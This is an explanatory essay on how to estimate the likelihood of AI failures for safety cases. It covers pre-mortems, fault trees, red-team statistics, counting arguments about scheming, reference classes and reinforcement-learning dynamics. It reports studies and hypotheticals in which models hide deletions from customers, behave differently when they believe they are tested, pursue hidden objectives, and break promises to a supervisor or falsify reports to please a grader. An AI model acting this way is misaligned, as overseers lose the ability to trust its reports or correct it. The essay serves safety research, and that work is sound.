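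Klein supports the method with an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which he says showed a 30 per cent increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, corrects this description. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain an event either as something that had certainly happened or as something that might happen. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they treated the event as certain. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so Klein added the word "correctly" himself.

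Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested how a pre-mortem affects confidence in a plan. They gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned each student to one of five conditions. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists the conditions as a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, and a control. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

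A smaller experiment found a similar drop. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students consider a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task.

None of this shows whether anyone's probabilities became more accurate. Suppose a student's confidence in the flu plan falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The new figure is more accurate only if the plan's real chance of success is below 70 per cent, and the experiment measured the students' confidence, not that chance. Keysor and colleagues left the effect on forecasts to future studies.

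There is better evidence that pre-mortems improve the list itself. Gallop and colleagues (2016) gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project in which something costly and unexpected had gone wrong. A panel judged the teams' answers without knowing which method each had used. According to *The premortem*, teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and more often found the problem that had occurred in the real project. This compares the teams' answers with what actually happened, but for only one project. Dickinson also describes an experiment with 111 auditors, in which a pre-mortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming.

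A pre-mortem may also steer people towards particular kinds of explanation. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A pre-mortem made people less confident, but it also made them blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals with their own goals, and an engineering team may behave differently. Still, a developer whose staff mostly list causes such as "the customer gave unclear instructions" should probably ask them for a second list, limited to the company's own mistakes.

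### Scenarios for events on a national scale

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center applied the idea to a much larger failure in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and others. The paper discusses how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It offers two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

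Falsifiable predictions are an advantage over an ordinary pre-mortem, which produces nothing that can later be judged right or wrong. But a prediction about how an attack will occur can be tested only after an attack. Nine correct predictions would show an understanding of the route, but not whether the attack had been likely, since even a very improbable event has to happen in some particular way.

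Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call *dark speculation*. Some participants write catastrophic scenarios, and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each one. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should run an exercise for the most severe AI risks, modelled on one from an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded on a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven in the morning. It specified the wind direction and the area of contamination, and insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

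The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes occur at random with some average frequency and each causes a loss of random size. If one kind of catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion, it adds $200 million to the expected loss each year. An analyst who counts only past events leaves out every kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide possible events into those already observed, those imagined but never observed, and those never imagined. Writing scenarios moves events out of the third group, so estimates can include them. Under certain assumptions about the cost of writing scenarios, the resulting estimates are more complete and better calibrated than estimates from past events alone.

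The proposal calls for scenarios that detail causes and possible countermeasures, so that underwriters have something to assess. It also calls for the writers and underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because writers may grow attached to their stories, and vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is. Underwriters can lower an estimate when they find that a frightening story depends on implausible steps.

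The terrorism programme supports the proposal less than it appears to. Insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off, and the passage that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce covers only losses. Underwriters have data on what buildings and medical care cost, but no comparable data on how often an AI system does something that no AI system has done before. The exercise therefore shows that insurers can estimate the harm from an unprecedented event, but not that they can estimate its frequency, which is harder.

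### Missing branches

A list can look complete when important routes to failure are missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches included the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition and vandalism. The last branch, "all other problems", was a *catch-all*, an entry that stands for every route not named. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

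Other participants saw a version with three of the named branches removed. They should have assigned all the cases from those branches to the catch-all. Students who saw the full tree had assigned it about 8 cases in 100. Students whose tree lacked the starting system, the ignition and vandalism should have assigned it about 47, but they assigned it only 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for the catch-all rose by only about half as much as it should have.

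The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes someone has listed for them. It cannot show which group was closer to the truth without records of why cars fail to start.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't fully account for causes missing from a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The main reason was that people did not think of the missing causes. Unclear categories added to the error, but trust in the tree explained none of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

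If the coding agent's fault tree had no branch for full disks, a reviewer would probably find it about as convincing as a tree that had one. Warning the reviewer that the tree may be incomplete might not help much, since misplaced trust was not the problem. It would probably be better for reviewers to list causes themselves before they see the developer's list.

### Estimating how much is missing

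Statistics offers a way to estimate the size of the gap without knowing what is in it. Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts to get the coding agent to misbehave and sorts the failures into kinds. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, and eight turn up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next attempt will show a kind nobody has seen yet is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of attempts) = 8/2,000 = 0.4 per cent

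Alan Turing came up with the idea while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because, if the 2,000 attempts are shuffled, the last one shows a kind absent from all the others only if it is one of the eight. The chance of that is 8 in 2,000, and the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind should be almost the same.

At that rate, the team can expect a new kind of failure in about the next 250 attempts, so it should keep going. If it makes another 2,000 attempts and only two kinds of failure have then appeared exactly once, the estimate falls to 2 in 4,000, or 0.05 per cent. With counts this small, the true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If "dropped the customers table" and "dropped the invoices table" had each appeared once, and the team counted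 them as one kind seen twice, the first estimate would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent.

Software engineers use the same estimate in *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzzer may run for weeks without finding a bug, and its users have to decide when to stop. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that they treat fuzzing like a wildlife survey, in which each input is a sample and each part of the program it reaches is a species. If 100 million inputs have reached 50 parts of the program exactly once each, the next input has about a 1 in 2 million chance of reaching somewhere new. If a bug lies in code that no input has reached, the next input has at most about that chance of finding it.

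The shuffling argument requires every attempt to come from the same process, but modern fuzzers change their process during a run. They build later inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so they get better at exploring, and an estimate based on the whole run can be too low. Human red-teamers also learn from their successes. A red team's estimate describes attempts meant to cause trouble, so it cannot be multiplied by 10 million customer runs to get the number of failures a month. It also gives a trivial new failure the same weight as a disastrous one.

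A developer with two red teams can compare their findings to estimate how many kinds of failure both teams missed. Ecologists estimate a fish population the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the kinds there are, which would put the total at about 30. Between them the teams have found 25, so about five are still to be found.

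This calculation works if the teams search independently and every kind of failure is equally easy for a given team to find. Suppose the agent has 20 easy failures, which each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 difficult ones, which each has a 10 per cent chance of finding. Each team will find about 20 kinds, and about 16 of them will be the same. The calculation then gives a total of about 24, so the teams would conclude that they had missed almost nothing, when they had missed about 16 of the 40. Two teams that use the same auditing tool and the same published list of attacks will tend to make this error, because they will find the same failures difficult.

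Neither estimate accounts for hidden failures. If the agent deletes data only when it believes that nobody is testing it, the red team never sees that kind of failure, so it adds nothing to the count of single sightings. Both teams miss it, and their lists agree as closely as if it did not exist. The same is true of a failure that the judge model cannot recognise. An estimate of 0.05 per cent would then fairly describe what further red-teaming would find, but it would be no guide to what the agent does for customers.

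Developers can measure how well people find failures by planting one in a model, which they cannot do by comparing people's lists of possible failures. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A planted failure may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

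## When abstract arguments about likelihood mislead

The coding agent's fault tree includes the possibility that an agent notices a deletion and conceals it. Including this failure doesn't show how likely it is, and tests may miss an agent that is good at concealment. People who still need an estimate often rely on general arguments, such as that most possible aims are bad ones, or that new technology usually turns out fine. Because these arguments need no data, people can use them to conclude confidently that the failure is likely or that it is unlikely.

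### Counting the ways to go wrong

According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general form of a *counting argument* is that an X is much more likely than a Y if there are many more possible Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y.

The best-known argument of this kind appears in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on *scheming*, or deceptive alignment by a model with aims of its own. It holds that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific aims to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because behaving well for now helps with nearly all of them. On this view, there are "more" schemers that score well, so training will probably produce one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has made a similar argument. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer mean that the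 possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that even this version is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that both versions rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

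If every category of model is treated as equally likely, the chance that a model is a schemer depends on how the categories are divided, even when the model and its training stay the same. With two categories, schemers and non-schemers, the chance is one in two. If the non-schemers are split into models that do what users want and models that do whatever earns a high score, it falls to one in three. If the schemers are split instead, into those that want power and those that want to avoid retraining, it rises to two in three.

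Belrose and Pope also use a counting argument to reach a conclusion known to be false. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer the remaining pairs has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get almost every sum wrong. The argument therefore implies that the network would fail on new sums, but it learned to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built networks that do fail in this way, with nearly perfect accuracy on their training data but close to chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and ended at one that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data.

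Hubinger replies that people should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of patterns of behaviour. Among programs that are 100 bits long, a rule that takes 20 bits to write down leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow it. A rule that takes 60 bits leaves 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ programs follow it, about a trillion times fewer. Addition takes far fewer bits to write down than an arbitrary list of 100 million answers, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

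In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, and that the corrected count still favours bad aims. For example, an instruction to pick an aim at random is very short, and a capable model with almost any aim could score well by scheming. Another reader asks what the counting contributes once simplicity sets the weights. There is also more than one kind of simplicity. Byrnes notes that if training favours programs that need little computing, deception is less likely, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The corrected argument is coherent, but it can't yet produce a number because, as Hubinger accepts, nobody understands network weights well enough to do the count properly.

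One case suggests that how likely training is to produce each aim matters more than how many possible aims there are. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. The agent had learned the wrong aim, as the counting argument predicts, but it was a simple aim that people could understand and correct, rather than one picked at random from a vast number of possible aims.

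Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their objection to counting can't support that figure, because refuting a bad argument for expecting schemers doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Among their other reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle clue. That argument became weaker when researchers found how well models can distinguish tests from real conversations.

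### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to supply a starting probability for it. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses such classes to estimate the probability that AI with general abilities beyond those of humans will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how Freitas-Groff interpreted and combined the classes.

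The highest figures come from comparing AI with the arrival of a newly intelligent species. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, so the starting figure is 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant species. Other great apes are also intelligent, and those seven species have caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, so the average over all eight is 6.25 per cent. The average over some 450 species of primates is 0.11 per cent. The highest of these figures is about 450 times the lowest, although all three come from the same extinctions.

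Estimates based on past inventions that seemed threatening range from about 0.6 to 6 per cent. None of these inventions wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends on the prior and on how many inventions one counts. Under the Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff uses, seven harmless cases give a risk of about 6 per cent and eighty give about 0.6 per cent. Counting broad categories of invention therefore gives a much higher risk than counting each invention separately. Other supposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, average about 0.005 per cent over fifty years.

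Even the choice of average makes a large difference. The ordinary weighted mean of all the classes is about 4 per cent, while the geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.03 per cent. For example, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 have an ordinary mean of about 5 per cent and a geometric mean of 0.1 per cent.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives an even starker pair of reference classes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one and replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. People call trading examples like this "reference class tennis", and Alexander points out that choosing between the two classes takes as much argument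 as the original question did.

Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. This defence is reasonable because it narrows a dispute about a number to the question of whether humans are a fair comparison, on which people can offer evidence. As Carlsmith observes, for example, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence alone is evidently not enough to give one species control over another.

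The coding agent's developer faces a milder version of this problem. Human administrators, clean-up scripts and earlier coding agents all sometimes delete the wrong data, presumably at different rates, and the new agent resembles each of them in some ways.

### Treating ignorance as evidence

Another way to argue without data is to assume one outcome until somebody proves the other. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine.

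Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving a probability of 1 per cent to the one in which the aliens kill everyone would not help either. This counting argument for safety fails for the same reason as the one for danger. The estimate depends on how many outcomes the writer lists, so adding another hundred harmless ones would halve the estimated risk.

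The fallacy also occurs in ordinary science. Alexander recalls that doctors reassured people at the start of the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question. There was no chance of detecting such spread, so the lack of evidence should not have changed how likely anyone thought it was.

Under Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, a person who knows nothing about either word should answer 50 per cent when asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". But if bloxors might be greeblic, plorbic or neither, the same reasoning would give one in three. The rule is harmless as a reminder that ignorance doesn't make a probability zero, but 50 per cent is no more neutral than any other figure.

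Some people who expect disaster make failure the default instead. They compare building a superhuman AI to launching a new rocket for the first time, or to defending a computer against a skilled attacker, rather than to building one more bridge. If failure is normal, being unsure about the details is no comfort. That is correct, but the two sides disagree about whether AI is more like the rocket or the bridge. In a related criticism, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer no theory that data could refute when they argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have alien preferences and eventually kill everyone. This is a good reason not to take a precise probability from their argument, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. Treating it as such repeats the safe uncertainty fallacy.

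A safety case also starts by assuming failure, because the developer bears the burden of proof. That rule only determines who must produce the evidence, so a regulator can require a developer to show that its agent is safe without believing that the agent is probably dangerous.

### Similar models and missing motives

Developers also make abstract arguments for safety, often that a new model closely resembles an earlier one with a good record. Suppose an earlier version of the coding agent had completed 360 million customer runs without deleting forbidden data, enough to show that it met the tolerated rate. If the new version is the same model with a few more weeks of reinforcement learning, the developer might want to use that record as evidence that the new version is safe too.

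A developer can use one model's failure rate to estimate a similar model's only if the extra training between them did not change the behaviour in question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning and finds that its earlier behaviour helped to predict its later behaviour, but that how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically. Similarity between two models is therefore some evidence, but a developer who relies on it for a rate as low as one in 120 million has to show that training could not have changed the rate by even a tiny amount.

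Another misleading argument is that a model is unlikely to do harm because it has no motive. In the coding agent's fault tree, most of the ways it could destroy a customer's orders don't require one. For example, a clean-up script that covers too many folders will delete the data whether or not the agent has a motive.

An example from Belrose and Pope shows the limits of the argument, although they use it to make a different point. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans for operations and chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even with a huge number of plans to choose from, the system would not blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits. It would more likely choose something odd, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This is a plausible reason to doubt that the system would scheme, but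 patients would still be harmed by going without surgery.

The argument is more relevant to the concealed deletion, since concealment does seem to need a motive. But training might supply one. If reporting mistakes lowers an agent's score, an agent that cares about its score has a reason to omit them.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some critics reject numerical estimates of these risks altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of human extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers", because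 there are no past cases and no comparable theory, which leaves only personal judgement.

A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but such events affect the total score so little that the error would hardly show. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take many millions of forecasts, assuming each forecasts different events. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than most people ever make.

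Their objection applies only to public policy, where a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A safety case can inform either kind of decision. A developer may use a rough estimate to decide where to spend its testing budget, but the same estimate needs a much better justification if a regulator relies on it.

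*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) calls a probability *canonical* if people who start from different reasonable theories roughly agree on it once they have seen the evidence. Its central claim is that the probability of a catastrophe with no precedent can't be canonical. Another year without disaster fits both the theory that AI is safe and the theory that disaster will come later, so it hardly changes the odds between them. New evidence may even drive people further apart. If a model finds many security holes, one person may conclude that AI is escaping human control, while another expects the scare to bring in regulation and lower the risk.

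The essay overstates its case when it claims that even a thousand safe years would not settle the disagreement. A theory that puts the risk at 1 per cent a year implies only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a thousand safe years, so that record would all but refute it. The essay's claim holds only for theories that predict failures under new conditions, which the record doesn't cover.

The usual reply to all these objections is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. A company that cares only about expected cost and declines to buy the safeguard is acting as if the chance of the loss is below 1 per cent, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Alexander similarly complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent.

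The reply is correct, and it is most useful for finding out when the accuracy of the estimate matters, though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. If reasonable estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, they fall on both sides of the 1 per cent threshold, so the decision depends on whose estimate is right. If the safeguard cost only $1,000, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000, and every estimate in that range would justify buying it.

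*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also suggests that people who disagree look for an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and agree before any test what each result would mean. For the coding agent, believers and sceptics might agree that an agent willing to hide a deletion from customers would first learn to care more about its score than about what its developers want, and researchers can test for that preference.

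### Turning an argument into an experiment

The abstract argument is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever a scoring system, or *grader*, rates highly, so enough of it will produce models that pursue high ratings for their own sake or as a means to something else. For years this was hard to check, because a model that pursues high ratings behaves just like one that aims to help its developers whenever the most helpful behavior is also the one rated highest.

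In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed in order to distinguish following the developers from following the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Both copies then faced the same task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but can finish the job only by using it. If the model follows its developers, the second copy should break the promise more often than the first. If it follows the grader, the first copy should break it more often.

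The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the largest effect came from convincing it that honesty would earn a higher score. The gap also grew in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

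Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and invented European laws. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

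The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Redwood Research had trained another model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one matter of style, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

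The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

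Other researchers are studying why a trait spreads during training. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a model in which patterns of computation inside an AI gain or lose influence through selection, much as genes do. This offers a principled way to weight the possibilities that counting arguments treat as equal, based on how common each pattern is at the start and how strongly training favours it.

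*Beam Model Technical Report* applies an equation from population genetics to both quantities. In this equation, each training batch multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor that depends on how much better than average the behaviour scores. The report used one run to set the equation's learning constant and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. According to the report, the equation predicted behaviour after training more accurately than the starting frequency alone.

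Small advantages compound quickly. The coding agent's 20,000 clean tests leave open a failure rate of up to 1.5 in 10,000. If the agent started at that rate and each batch of further training raised the odds of a concealed deletion by 1 per cent, then after 1,000 batches it would make a concealed deletion in about 76 per cent of runs. If each batch lowered the odds by 1 per cent instead, an agent with the same clean record at the start would end at a rate of about 1 in 150 million, just inside the tolerated limit.

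Concealment can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait, which the reward ignores, became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that never appeared could not spread. This last result is a sound argument for safety in principle, but the absence of a trait in 20,000 runs does not show that it never appears.

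In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and is meant to give people a shared basis for testing arguments they have so far made in words. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many kinds of tasks, such as seeking reward.

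*Physics of RL* reaches the same prediction with a toy model. If there are a hundred kinds of training task, a trick that works on only one of them is rewarded in 1 per cent of the training, while reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, can be rewarded in all of it. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Developers could test this by training copies of one model on different numbers of task types and measuring each copy as Højmark and colleagues did. The result would still be only a tendency under certain kinds of training. Estimating a rate of concealed deletions from it would take further measurements on the agent itself.

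### Tests for an abstract argument

A developer can often tell whether a general argument belongs in a safety case by asking a few questions about it. Suppose a reviewer argues that the coding agent will probably delete forbidden data because there are countless ways to damage a database and only one way to leave it intact.

The argument that an agent will probably delete something has four weaknesses. First, it would apply equally to human administrators, most of whom do a day's work without destroying anything. Second, it doesn't fit the known cases. If deletions were likely in any given run, the 20,000 test runs would have included some. Third, its conclusion depends on what is counted. Counting commands instead of outcomes reverses it, because most of the commands an agent can give, such as those that read a file or run a test, do no damage. Fourth, it concludes only that a deletion will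 "probably" happen, which can't be compared with the tolerated rate of 8.3 deletions per billion runs.

The developer also can't show that its agent is safe by answering that the agent does only what training rewarded. The same argument would imply that every model trained this way is safe, including the late version of o3 that broke its promises. The argument also depends on whether "what training rewarded" means following instructions or finishing the task, and the only failure rate it allows is zero, which nobody believes.

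A narrower argument works better. When a disk is nearly full, deleting old data lets the agent finish its task, and finishing earns a high score, so further training should make such deletions more common. This argument doesn't imply that every agent will fail, it fits what happened with o3, and it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the possibilities. It supports only a prediction that deletions will increase, so to find the rate, the developer would have to fill some disks and count the deletions at several points in training.

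## Adding detail without raising the estimate

To test whether the coding agent deletes forbidden data when a disk is nearly full, the developer has to imagine a particular situation, which might go like this. On the night before a big sale, a retailer's server is 97 per cent full. The agent has orders to leave the customer database alone, but it finds a copy with an unfamiliar name, deletes it to make room for an update, and reports only that it "freed some space". This story helps people see how the failure could happen and what to test, but it is much less probable than the failure itself, because the agent could delete data on another night, on an emptier disk, or for another reason. Each added detail rules out some of those possibilities, yet often makes the failure seem more likely.

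### The conjunction fallacy

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman tested for it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

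One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The effect was smaller when the added cause was more obvious. Forecasters gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 per cent, compared with 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

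Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. That rose to 50 per cent when the first finding said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. A story in which the coding agent hides a deletion to protect its score may be more convincing for the same reason, although the agent could also leave the deletion out of its report without that motive.

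Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, they couldn't have compared the two and taken the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion". But this also means that no forecaster gave two contradictory answers. Someone who had never thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably have given a higher figure once the question mentioned it, so the longer question may have partly corrected an estimate that was too low.

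That explanation doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. In other groups, two changes to the questions reduced the error:

| Question | Share who made the error |
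|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, after estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many biases disappear when questions are about frequencies, a claim Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this experiment, counting people made the error much rarer but did not eliminate it. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to provoke the error, so their figures don't show how common it is in everyday judgements.

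### Imagining an outcome

A story may raise an estimate even if it gives no reasons. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. Having some students also explain the result they imagined made no further difference.

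In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. The effect therefore varies even between closely related predictions. Carroll thinks events seem more likely when they are easier to imagine. If so, a developer should be wary of estimates its staff give right after a pre-mortem, in which they imagine the failure as certain.

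### Splitting an event into parts

The details in a story narrow the event. Listing the ways an event could happen leaves the event as broad as before, so the list should not change its probability unless it reminds people of something they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually seems more probable. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

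s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for each, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Splitting H into named parts tends to raise s(H), and splitting A tends to raise s(A).

Suppose reviewers estimate the probability that the coding agent will make a concealed deletion within a year. If the support is 1 for "it will" and 4 for "it won't", their estimate is 1/5, or 20 per cent. If a list of dropped tables, full disks and bad scripts doubles the support for "it will", the estimate rises to 2/6, or 33 per cent. An equally detailed account of how the year could pass without such a deletion might double the support for "it won't" to 8 and bring the estimate back to 20 per cent.

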